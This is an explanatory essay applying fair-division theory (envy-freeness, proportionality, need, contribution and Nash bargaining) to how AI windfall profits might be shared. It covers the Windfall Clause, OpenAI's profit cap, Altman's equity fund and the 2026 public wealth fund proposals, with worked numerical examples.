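# Fair Division and the Distribution of AI Windfall Profits

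## The question and the criteria for a fair division

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how to split something among several parties who each have a claim to it. The textbook cases are small, such as an inheritance or a cake. If advanced AI earns a few firms more money than any firm has ever made, someone will have to decide how to divide a much larger sum, including who receives a share and how large each share is. In this literature, "windfall profits" are annual profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. The usual threshold is for a single firm to earn 1% of gross world product (the total yearly output of the world economy), which is currently more than a trillion dollars.

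Proposals for sharing AI windfall profits differ first in whom they would pay. Under a Windfall Clause, a firm makes a binding promise, before the profits exist, to donate a rising share of any windfall for the good of humanity. A citizens' dividend would regularly pay the same amount to every eligible citizen of one country. International benefit sharing covers deliberate efforts to give other countries resources for building AI, access to AI systems, or part of the profits.

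In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out in some detail how much a firm might owe, but they mostly left open who should get the money. They asked whether every state should get an equal share, whether the money should be divided per head, and whether poorer states should get more, or get it sooner. Two of the sketches in their appendix differ on this. One is a fund whose experts would pay for whatever projects raise global welfare most, and the other is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

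O'Keefe and colleagues had two main reasons for expecting the profits to concentrate. Automation could shift a company's income from wages to its owners, and relatively few people own most capital. The AI industry could also end up with very few firms, because serving one more customer costs little, size brings economies of scale, and a general system can apply what it learns in one market to the next. But they noted that AI might instead produce many separate monopolies, one per industry, if capabilities proved hard to transfer between fields, and that economists were far from agreeing on which outcome was more likely. In either case, most people would own little or no stock in the winning firms, so their share would depend on some rule for dividing the gains.

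People who write about AI windfalls rarely name the formal criteria of fair division, but most of their arguments rely on at least one of them.

### The criteria

The modern theory began in Poland during the Second World War, when the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus took up the problem in occupied Lvov, according to Discover's *Dividing the Spoils*. Steinhaus wanted each player to get what they considered a fair share. This criterion, now called proportionality, requires that each of n recipients get at least 1/n of the whole by their own valuation.

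Steinhaus's colleague Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure that relies on each person's own valuation. In an example from MacTutor's *Knaster*, three heirs inherit a car and write down what they think it is worth: Ann £9,000, Bob £8,100 and Carol £7,200. Ann, the highest bidder, takes the car and pays Bob £3,000 and Carol £2,700. Each heir ends up with £300 more than a third of what they think the car is worth, so the division is proportional.

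Carol may still have a complaint, since Bob got £300 more in cash than she did. The economist Duncan Foley made this kind of comparison into a criterion in 1967. A division is envy-free when no recipient prefers another's share to their own. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, concedes that a more neutral term than "envy-free" might be more accurate. Knaster's division fails this test, but the division would be envy-free if Ann paid Bob and Carol the same sum, anywhere from £2,700 to £3,000 each. More generally, Alkan, Gale and Demange (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, proved that when people divide indivisible objects along with a large enough amount of money, some division is both envy-free and efficient.

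A division is efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, studied efficiency together with the requirement that nobody envies anyone else's share. If people can split the goods finely, and under standard assumptions about their preferences, giving everyone the same budget and letting them buy what they like at market prices meets both requirements. Nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have afforded any other person's basket but chose their own.

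The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin turned this into a theory of equality in 1981, relying heavily on Foley's and Varian's work, according to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on a desert island who get equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for the island's resources. The division counts as equal only if, at the end, no survivor would prefer someone else's bundle, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, explains that the test covers more than goods. If one survivor works hard and grows rich, the others have to ask whether they would want the riches together with the talent and effort behind them.

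Luck soon upsets the result. Crops fail, and some people are born unable to earn a living, when it is already too late to insure against it. Dworkin's remedy was hypothetical insurance, based on the cover people would have bought, on average, if they had all faced the same risk without knowing how it would turn out for them. Everyone pays the premium through taxes, and those who had the bad luck receive the benefit. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes, includes two objections. First, nobody chose the policy, so it is unclear how it can turn bad luck into the result of a choice. Second, the average policy might pay too little to cover what a disabled person needs.

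One could apply Dworkin's insurance device to AI by asking what cover people would have bought against machines making their skills worthless. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly describe windfall payments as "unemployability insurance", though they have in mind a cushion for displaced workers and do not calculate a premium. Unlike an equal dividend, Dworkin's scheme would pay claimants only the gap between the insured income and what they *could* earn, and they would have to prove that gap. Brown objects that someone whose best possible wage just reaches the insured level would get nothing on switching to easier or more congenial work, while a more talented person could take a large pay cut and still live decently.

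The need criterion gives larger shares to those who are worse off. It has a utilitarian version and a maximin version. The utilitarian version seeks the largest total welfare, which usually favours transfers to the poor because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, where the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone on $3,000 a year as to someone on $60,000. O'Keefe and colleagues add the caveat that redistribution can weaken the incentive to earn. Maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however small their gain and however large the loss to others. Economists took it seriously largely because of John Rawls's difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* notes, however, that Rawls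 applied that principle to "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, not to utility.

Unlike the previous criteria, the contribution criterion depends on where the money came from. Each party's share follows what it added to the value being divided. The best-known formula, the Shapley value, pays each party the average of what it adds to the total, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined. Arguments from contribution and need are often made together. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists among the aims of sharing AI profits both relief for people who lose their jobs and compensation for the human work behind training data. Contribution also complicates envy-freeness. The basic theory concerns goods that nobody had to produce, and Thomson notes that when people produce the goods and differ in productivity, there may be no division that is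 both envy-free and efficient.

Bargaining theory starts from what the parties can do without each other. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating, and set each one's utility at zero for the case where they fail to agree. Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet:

- No available alternative would make both parties better off.
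- If the situation is symmetrical, so is the outcome.
- Taking away options that the parties would not have chosen anyway leaves the outcome unchanged.

Utility has no natural unit, so the division also cannot depend on the scale used to measure either person's utility. The only rule that meets these criteria is to maximise the product of the two gains, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. When the parties can pay each other in money, and a dollar is worth about the same to a given party throughout the range at stake, each ends up with the same amount of money more than they would have had without a deal.

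Nash's solution takes the parties' starting positions as given, so its fairness depends on how fair those positions are. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution. The two solutions agree when the parties are simply dividing cash, so the choice between them matters mainly when the parties are bargaining over something else.

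### Why cash is a special case

Suppose three people divide $90 and each prefers more money to less. Proportionality requires that each get at least $30, which uses up the whole sum. Envy-freeness requires that nobody get more than anyone else, because the person with less would want to swap. Each criterion therefore allows only one division that hands out all the money, $30 each. Thomson treats this as the simplest problem in the field. With one good that everybody wants, any division that hands out all of it is efficient, so the remaining choice is purely ethical, and the answer is equal division if one sets aside differences in effort and talent.

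So for a cash windfall, these two criteria add nothing to "equal shares". The remaining arguments are about who counts as a recipient and whether their claims are equal. If states are the recipients, a small rich state and a large poor one get the same amount, and a citizen of the large state would envy a citizen of the small one. If people are the recipients, no citizen envies another, but the government of the small state would prefer the large state's total. Envy-freeness doesn't determine whose envy should count. Even "every person" needs a definition. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether their trust would cover all living individuals or only adults, and limiting it to adults would shift money away from countries with many children.

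Unequal claims also change the result. If one party's claim is twice as large as another's, a natural extension of proportionality gives that party twice the money, but the size of each claim has to be justified on other grounds, such as contribution or need.

A windfall need not be cash, however. Countries might receive computing power, access to models, or voting shares in an AI developer, and they may value these differently. In a hypothetical case, two countries, X and Y, divide 100 blocks of computing time and 100 voting shares. X has many engineers but few chips, and values a block at 3 points and a share at 1. Y has hardly any AI industry but wants a say in what the developer does, and values a block at 1 point and a share at 3. Splitting both resources equally gives each country 200 points. Giving X all the computing time and Y all the shares gives each country 300, and each would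 value the other's bundle at only 100. This division is envy-free, proportional, and better for both countries than equal halves, even though the bundles have nothing in common.

Many other divisions are also envy-free. X could receive as few as 67 blocks and no votes without envying Y. At the other extreme, X could receive every block and as many as 33 votes without Y envying X. This leaves a lot of room to bargain, and envy-freeness doesn't determine which division in that range to choose.

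This example relies on the standard test's questionable assumption that each party cares only about its own bundle. A government that regards its neighbour as a military rival may object to the neighbour having 100 blocks of computing time even if it has no use for them itself, and then the result above may not hold.

### Three countries and $100bn

The differences between the criteria are clearest when each is used to divide the same sum. Suppose an AI windfall makes $100bn available to three invented countries. A has 100 million people with an income of $60,000 each, B has 300 million on $15,000, and C has 600 million on $3,000. For simplicity, everyone within a country has the same income. Amounts per head are in brackets.

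| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares by state | $33.3bn ($333) | $33.3bn ($111) | $33.3bn ($56) |
| Equal shares by person | $10bn ($100) | $30bn ($100) | $60bn ($100) |
| Need (maximin, or utilitarian with logarithmic utility) | $0 | $0 | $100bn ($167) |
| Contribution, if set at 80/15/5 | $80bn ($800) | $15bn ($50) | $5bn ($8) |
| Nash bargaining, if A could keep $70bn without a deal | $80bn ($800) | $10bn ($33) | $10bn ($17) |

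The extreme result in the need row follows from the size of the income gap. The entire $100bn would raise income per person in C from $3,000 to about $3,167, which would still be the lowest by a wide margin. Both versions of the need criterion would send every dollar to C until its people caught up with B's, which would take about $7.2 trillion. This may be hard to sustain politically. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that residents of countries that get nothing might object even if the scheme maximised welfare, and suggested that projects in every country could receive a set amount, possibly in proportion to population.

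Equal payments per person do fairly well on need because most of the people in the example are poor. Measured by logarithmic utility, they achieve about two-thirds of the welfare gain from giving C everything. Equal shares by state achieve a little over two-fifths of that gain, and the contribution split achieves about an eighth.

The bargaining row extends Nash's two-party theory to three parties. It assumes that A's firms would make $70bn on their own and that the other $30bn depends on a deal with both B and C, perhaps because the firms need their markets. The three countries split that $30bn equally. C gains no advantage from being poor. A dollar may be worth 20 times as much there, but this only changes the scale of C's utility, which doesn't affect the Nash solution. The result depends mostly on the $70bn. If A could earn nothing alone, the same rule would give each country $33.3bn,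 as in the first row of the table. The choice of recipient also matters here. If the bargainers were a billion individuals instead of three governments, each would gain $30, and the totals would be $73bn for A, $9bn for B and $18bn for C.

The rows also differ in how much someone has to know or assume to fill them in. Equal shares by state require a list of states, and equal shares by person require a census. The need row requires income data and an assumption about how much a given sum is worth to people at different incomes. The 80/15/5 split and the $70bn fallback are made up, and in a real negotiation A would have good reason to argue for high figures and C for low ones.

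A gets $80bn under both of the last two rules only because of the numbers chosen. A could defend that sum by citing what its firms built or what they could earn alone, and each argument needs a different reply. Better data could settle how much A contributed or what it would earn alone, but not whether either fact should count for more than C's poverty. None of the criteria includes a rule for choosing among them.

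## The Windfall Clause and giving to all humanity

The idea of pledging an AI windfall before it exists goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that firms could honour it by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would be distributed to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral rule. Bostrom thought this would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm expects to reach the ceiling. O'Keefe and colleagues developed the suggestion into a contract between the firm and a "distributor", a separate body that would receive the money and could sue if the firm did not pay.

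Their argument depends on firms signing early, when they would give up only a small chance of distant profits. A firm that already expects a windfall would be giving up much more and would probably refuse. The benefits of signing begin at once, since customers and the researchers the firm wants to hire may think better of it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. They also argue that a firm that refuses to sign shouldn't expect to keep everything, because governments may tax it heavily or seize it if trillion-dollar profits arrive alongside mass unemployment. In bargaining terms, a firm that expects this has a weak fallback and could come out ahead by conceding a moderate share early.

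*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's notes on a paper by Bostrom and two of O'Keefe's co-authors, argues that everyone should share in the gains from superintelligent AI because it could endanger everyone alive. This reason does not depend on need or contribution.

Signing the Windfall Clause before anyone knows which firm will win resembles choosing behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, where people agree on rules without knowing what position they will occupy. This comparison is an inference from O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that it is better to renegotiate the social contract while economic conditions are "calm" than after some actors have become much richer. The resemblance is only partial, because the firms know that they are AI firms and roughly how good their chances are, and the people who would receive the money take no part in setting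 the terms. Someone who might turn out to be a subsistence farmer would probably demand that more be shared than a firm that knows it is an AI firm. Rawls designed the veil to prevent people from bargaining on the basis of their own prospects, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms with better prospects might commit to smaller shares, since the same promise costs them more in expectation.

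### What a signatory would owe

The "windfall function" sets the payment. The version that O'Keefe and colleagues use for illustration works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket.

| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Rate | Owed on profits of 2% of GWP | Owed on $5 trillion in a $268 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing | Nothing on the first $268bn |
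| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP | $24.12bn on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of GWP | $464bn on the last $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | – | – |
| Total | | 0.209% of GWP | $488.12bn |

In both cases the firm gives away about a tenth of its profits. A firm that just reaches 1% of GWP would owe less than 1% of its profits, and one that reached 10% would owe about 18%. Under Bostrom's version, with a trillion-dollar ceiling, the firm earning $5 trillion would give away $4 trillion, roughly eight times as much, but it would have no financial reason to earn more than the ceiling. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted higher profits always to leave signatories better off, partly so that they wouldn't hide their profits.

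The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. It roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity, and a record of small payments would make it harder for a firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company in that bracket. They put Apple at about 0.06% of GWP in 2018, using its profit after tax (before tax it was about 0.085%). Apple has since entered the bracket. It made about $133bn before tax in the year to September 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion, so it would have owed roughly $160m under the clause. Microsoft and Alphabet have also passed 0.1%. Apple would still need almost nine times its 2025 profit to reach the 20% bracket.

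A windfall of $488bn a year, divided among ten billion people, would give each person only about $49 a year. The notes on Bostrom's paper suggest that 0.00001% of GDP might be enough to give every human an income of $40,000, but that would require a world economy about 27 million times its present size.

### What the promise costs today

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost to a firm that in 2019 saw a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They assumed it would then owe $488.12bn every year for ever, and discounted at 10% a year. This gave the payments a present value of $64.9bn, and so an expected cost of $649m. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives an expected cost of about $1.1bn.

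They compared the $649m with the $414m that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year, and concluded that the clause would cost only 60% more. But the $649m is a one-off value covering every payment the firm would ever make, while Gilead's figure is for a single year. Spread over time at the same 10% rate, even the higher estimate of $1.1bn is equivalent to about $110m a year, roughly a quarter of Gilead's giving. On these assumptions, the clause would cost less than their comparison suggests.

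The expected cost depends much more on the assumptions than on the choice of formula. If a firm put its chance of the same windfall at 10% and expected it in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207bn. A leading developer that believes its own forecasts might now be closer to this case than to the first. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, so the first firms to sign may be the least likely to pay.

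Their legal case also rests on the low expected cost. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets directors give company money away if the gift is reasonable and they believe it serves the company. Its courts treat the 10% of taxable income that a company can deduct for charity as a rough guide, and payments under a triggered clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors make it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100m. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3bn, which would have been absurd pay at such a small company, but they were worth far less when Facebook issued them. The argument seems sound for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, but directors facing an expected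 cost of $207bn would need to show much larger benefits.

### When competitors would sign

Firms might also sign because the clause makes their competition less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A parameter called "enmity" measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). When every firm knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

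Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. Now suppose all firms pledge half the prize to causes they value at 80 cents per dollar given. The loser gets some benefit from the donations, so losing is less bad for it. In the model, enmity falls by a factor of (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*), where *t* is the share pledged and *d* is the value lost per dollar donated, here 0.2. Effective enmity drops to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. If the full prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, even though it gives away half the prize. Its rival's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. Pledging 79% would remove the risk.

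Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from signing a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. They also found that firms that learn their rivals' capabilities after signing rarely want to withdraw. A clause might therefore still attract signatures after a leader has emerged. This is a more optimistic conclusion than the argument from ignorance alone would suggest.

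But the result depends heavily on how much firms care about the causes. If the firms in the example valued a donated dollar at only 20 cents, the leader's payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.18 and it would refuse to sign. If they didn't value donations at all, the clause would not improve safety. The model also assumes that any windfall comes with a risk of disaster, and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Unlike a firm still competing, one that has already won safely has had the benefit of a safer race and only has the payment left to make.

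### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the firms. They sketch three possible distributors, each of which fits a different idea of a fair share.

The expert-run Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund comes closest to the utilitarian version of the need criterion, since the projects that raise welfare most per dollar are usually in the poorest countries. Because the fund would control so much money, the sketch includes many safeguards. Several managers would have to approve each grant, none could approve a grant that mainly benefits their own country, and an outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. One optional safeguard, a limit on what any single country can receive, could work against the fund's aim if the best projects are all in a few countries.

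The Windfall Trust would have everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, so if it pays out in cash, it corresponds to equal shares by person. It would probably do less good per dollar than the first fund. O'Keefe and colleagues cite estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that deworming and malaria prevention achieve more than cash grants. People who each receive $49 are also unlikely to pool it for a vaccine or some other public good. The trust could also offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would send some of the money back to investors. That might help persuade firms to sign, but it would leave less for the beneficiaries to spend.

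The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and hunger. This favours the poor without promising any person or country a particular share. The argument for its fairness is that governments have already agreed on the goals. But the fund's teams would generally have to use AI or deal with AI's effects, and the best way to reduce hunger may have nothing to do with AI.

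Effectiveness and legitimacy conflict most clearly in the first fund. O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some voice in how the money is spent, which is hard to reconcile with a fund that spends nothing in many countries. The set sum per country they suggested would help, and it may not reduce the welfare gain much. In the earlier three-country example, suppose $30bn of the $100bn is divided in proportion to population and the poorest country gets the rest. With logarithmic utility, this achieves about 90% of the welfare gain from giving the poorest country all $100bn.

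To win firms over, O'Keefe and colleagues would consider letting them influence the spending, but *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticises a version in which the chief executive directs the money. One reason to worry is that rivals would probably value donations less if the winner's chief executive chose the causes. The race model suggests that losing would then be worse for them, and the clause would do less for safety.

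### Objections and replies

The simplest alternative is to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that elected governments have more legitimacy than a private fund and more power to collect. Their main reply is that a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects it, which will probably be rich already, while a contract can send money anywhere. A firm can also sign the clause now, without waiting for a political majority. The clause wouldn't prevent taxation, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace it. These are good reasons to have a clause while no such tax exists. But a voluntary promise, unlike a tax, can raise only as much as firms are willing to give.

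Investors might prefer firms that haven't signed the clause, since those firms can offer higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares instead of cash, so that the firm could still raise money by selling preferred shares to new investors. Those investors would then have a claim on the windfall ahead of humanity's. Making the clause binding only once every competitor has signed would avoid the problem, but it would let a single firm block the scheme.

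Firms that sign may later try to escape the clause. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid the clause for that year alone. The figure fits a clause like Bostrom's, which takes everything above $1 trillion. The firm would owe about $2 trillion under the illustrative function with world output at $117 trillion, which would still give it a strong incentive to contest the clause.

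O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to some obvious ways a firm might try to avoid the clause. The clause could count the profits of all subsidiaries, and American company law generally stops a firm from paying dividends out of money it owes to others. Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed shouldn't help either, because the sale price would count as profit. If the technology is worth $3 trillion to the firm, and shareholders would keep $1 trillion of that after the clause, selling it for $2 trillion would leave them worse off.

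John Bridge, then a law student, was not convinced. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, he describes a majority shareholder who privately believes that one business unit has an 80% chance of triggering the clause. The shareholder gets the firm to swap the unit for shares in a company that hasn't signed the clause, and the firm passes those shares to its own shareholders. To undo the deal, the distributor would have to prove the unit's value and show that both the firm and the buyer had acted in bad faith.

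Bridge's wider concern is that under English law, breaking the promise may be cheaper than keeping it. Courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if they regard that chance as "remote speculation", and a judge might see a trillion-dollar AI profit that way until shortly before it appears. Courts can also order a firm to keep its promise, but they generally won't if money would be an adequate remedy, if the distributor gave nothing in return, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent buyer. The American legal argument for letting directors sign relies on a windfall being very unlikely, which is also what could prevent an English court from awarding damages.

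The problem arises mostly when a firm breaks the promise early, since a court is unlikely to doubt profits that the firm has already reported. Bridge suggested having a panel of experts value the loss, and having firms promise a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to make a firm hand over. Bridge considered none of the fixes foolproof and shelved the project in 2023.

A firm rich enough to owe a windfall might also be able to defy or corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

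### What firms have done so far

No AI developer has announced that it has signed a Windfall Clause. A non-profit organisation now uses the name Windfall Trust, but it works on policy for AI's economic effects and does not pay dividends to the world's population.

The closest thing to a Windfall Clause at a leading developer was OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further returns going to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130bn, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

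Unlike the cap, the shares can benefit the foundation long before any windfall. In an extreme windfall, however, they would give it about a quarter of the gains, before any dilution, whereas the cap would have given it nearly everything above the limit. On $5 trillion of profits, a 26% share would still be $1.3 trillion, compared with $488bn under the illustrative function. But the board chooses the causes, and no rule entitles any person or country to any of the money. The foundation's first large commitment was $25bn for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

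## Equal dividends for the citizens of one country

A citizens' dividend would give everyone in a country the right to the same payment, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's grants. The best-known plan of this kind for AI comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Income taxes would then work badly, so he proposed taxing companies and land instead.

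### Altman's American Equity Fund

Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal part of the proceeds. Because the tax is on market value, a company would start paying more as soon as investors expected it to make large profits, whereas a Windfall Clause would bring in very little until the profits arrived.

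Altman estimated that the fund would pay each adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. The essay's assumptions give almost the same figure:

- American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion.
- Both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion.
- The tax would reduce these values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
- A 2.5% tax would then raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

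About $8,500 of this would come from companies and $5,100 from land. If asset values didn't grow at all, the total would be $6,800.

The 15% fall looks too small. Suppose an asset pays its owner 4% of its price each year and investors expect those payments to grow steadily. After a permanent 2.5% tax, investors who want the same return as before will need a yield of 6.5%, so the price should fall by about 38%. That would reduce the payment to roughly $9,800. The estimate also counts every company, although small ones would be exempt. The full rates would apply only after GDP had grown by 50%, as it did over the 13 years up to 2019. Faster growth from AI could more than make up for all this.

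Even the lower figure is far more than the $49 a year each person would get from the $488bn windfall in the earlier example. Much of the difference arises because fewer people are eligible. Altman's $3.4 trillion would come to $340 each if it were divided among ten billion people.

Equal payments would also redistribute wealth within the country, because the tax depends on what people own. On Altman's figures, an adult with $544,000 in taxed shares and land would break even. Most Americans have much less. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest 10% own 93% of all shares.

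### Shares or cash

Altman wanted people to own part of the companies, partly because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, whereas all shareholders want the share price to rise. He added a psychological argument in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar held by the research organisation GovAI. He said that if Amazon's share price rises by 25%, someone who got $3,000 in cash may resent Jeff Bezos, but someone who got an Amazon share will be pleased.

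The other speaker, the tax economist William Gale of the Brookings Institution, expected little difference in the short run. Gale thought that over ten or twenty years, shares could help more people build savings, since people are less likely to spend shares than cash. But this benefit depends on people keeping the shares. Altman's plan would stop people from selling or borrowing against future payments, but would let them sell shares they had already received. People who needed money for rent would probably sell, and ownership could become concentrated again.

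Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about how to administer the tax. If a government taxes only companies and land, people can move their money into gold, art and yachts, but taxing all wealth requires valuing things that nobody trades. Altman replied that companies have a share price, and that yachts matter less because they don't compound in value.

This reply works best for listed companies. Altman would let large private companies put off the tax for a limited number of years until they listed their shares. Local governments could estimate land values, and if too many sale prices were far from the estimates, they would have to reassess all the other properties in the area. To stop companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad, Altman would look at how much of their revenue came from America. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, since the United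 States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

Altman also conceded that companies could reduce their tax by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it. Critics often object that AI taxes discourage investment. In GovAI's transcript, Gale rejected Bill Gates's proposed robot tax partly for this reason and partly because a washing machine might count as a robot. Gale suggested that a tax on consumption, combined with a basic income, could help poorer households without these problems.

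### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI did not specify who would provide the initial money.

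By July, OpenAI was reportedly in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, with other leading AI companies doing the same. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued OpenAI's part at $42.6bn. That is about $125 for each of America's roughly 342 million people. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $6.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would apply to any company with more than $200m in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each company would have to issue as many new shares as already exist and give them to the government, which would then hold a 50% stake. Companies with other lines of business would first have 90 days to separate them from their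 AI business. Altman's 2.5% tax would also transfer half of the original owners' stake, but over about 28 years.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimated that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This is correct if the fund is worth $7 trillion, since 5% of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each before administrative costs. But the fund might be worth less, because investors might value the companies less once the government had half the votes.

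The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. Without selling any, the fund would need $350bn a year in dividends. Companies would have to pay about $700bn in total, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount. Some chipmakers are very profitable, but *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) described the AI developers preparing to list their shares as loss-making. The $1,000 isn't guaranteed either, because Congress would have to approve the spending and could put some of it into health care, education or housing.

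President Trump has supported the general idea without publishing a plan. In June, he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash. A public stake wouldn't automatically produce a dividend. Fortune (2026) pointed out that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government, with no particular use set in advance.

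| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Size of the share | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund, 2021 | Large companies and private landowners | Citizens over 18, equally | 2.5% of value each year | Not specified, though citizens would receive shares |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | Left open | Every citizen | Left open | Left open |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Companies with over $200m in AI receipts | People in the United States, through payments or services | 50% of shares, including a matching stake when companies issue more | A seven-member public commission |
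| Donated stakes under discussion, July 2026 | Leading AI companies, voluntarily | The public, possibly through yearly dividends | 5% of shares | Unsettled |

Congress hasn't passed Sanders's bill. If it did, the companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to a Congressional Research Service report covered in Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills. These would target AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), but may not include a wealth fund.

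In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on a survey in which 69% of respondents supported forcing AI companies to give half of their stock to a public wealth fund. People who support the transfer may disagree about how to divide the returns, so the result isn't direct evidence of support for equal dividends.

### Why everyone would get the same

Sanders's bill calls AI a "public resource" built on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. If that knowledge belongs to everyone, equal dividends are a natural way to share what it earns. Altman makes a similar argument for taxing land, since much of a plot's value comes from the businesses, transport and people around it, which the landowner didn't create.

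The bill also accuses AI companies of taking the work of hundreds of millions of people without permission or payment. This is an argument from contribution, and it doesn't lead as easily to equal shares. A journalist with thousands of articles in the training data seems to have a larger claim than someone who has never published anything. One could still defend equal payments on the practical ground that nobody can measure each person's contribution well enough.

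Altman's main argument for taxing companies is that a society won't last without both growth and a reasonable opportunity for everyone to benefit from it. This supports giving everyone something, but not necessarily the same amount. Extra help for people who lose their jobs might do more for stability than sending the same cheque to people whose incomes are rising.

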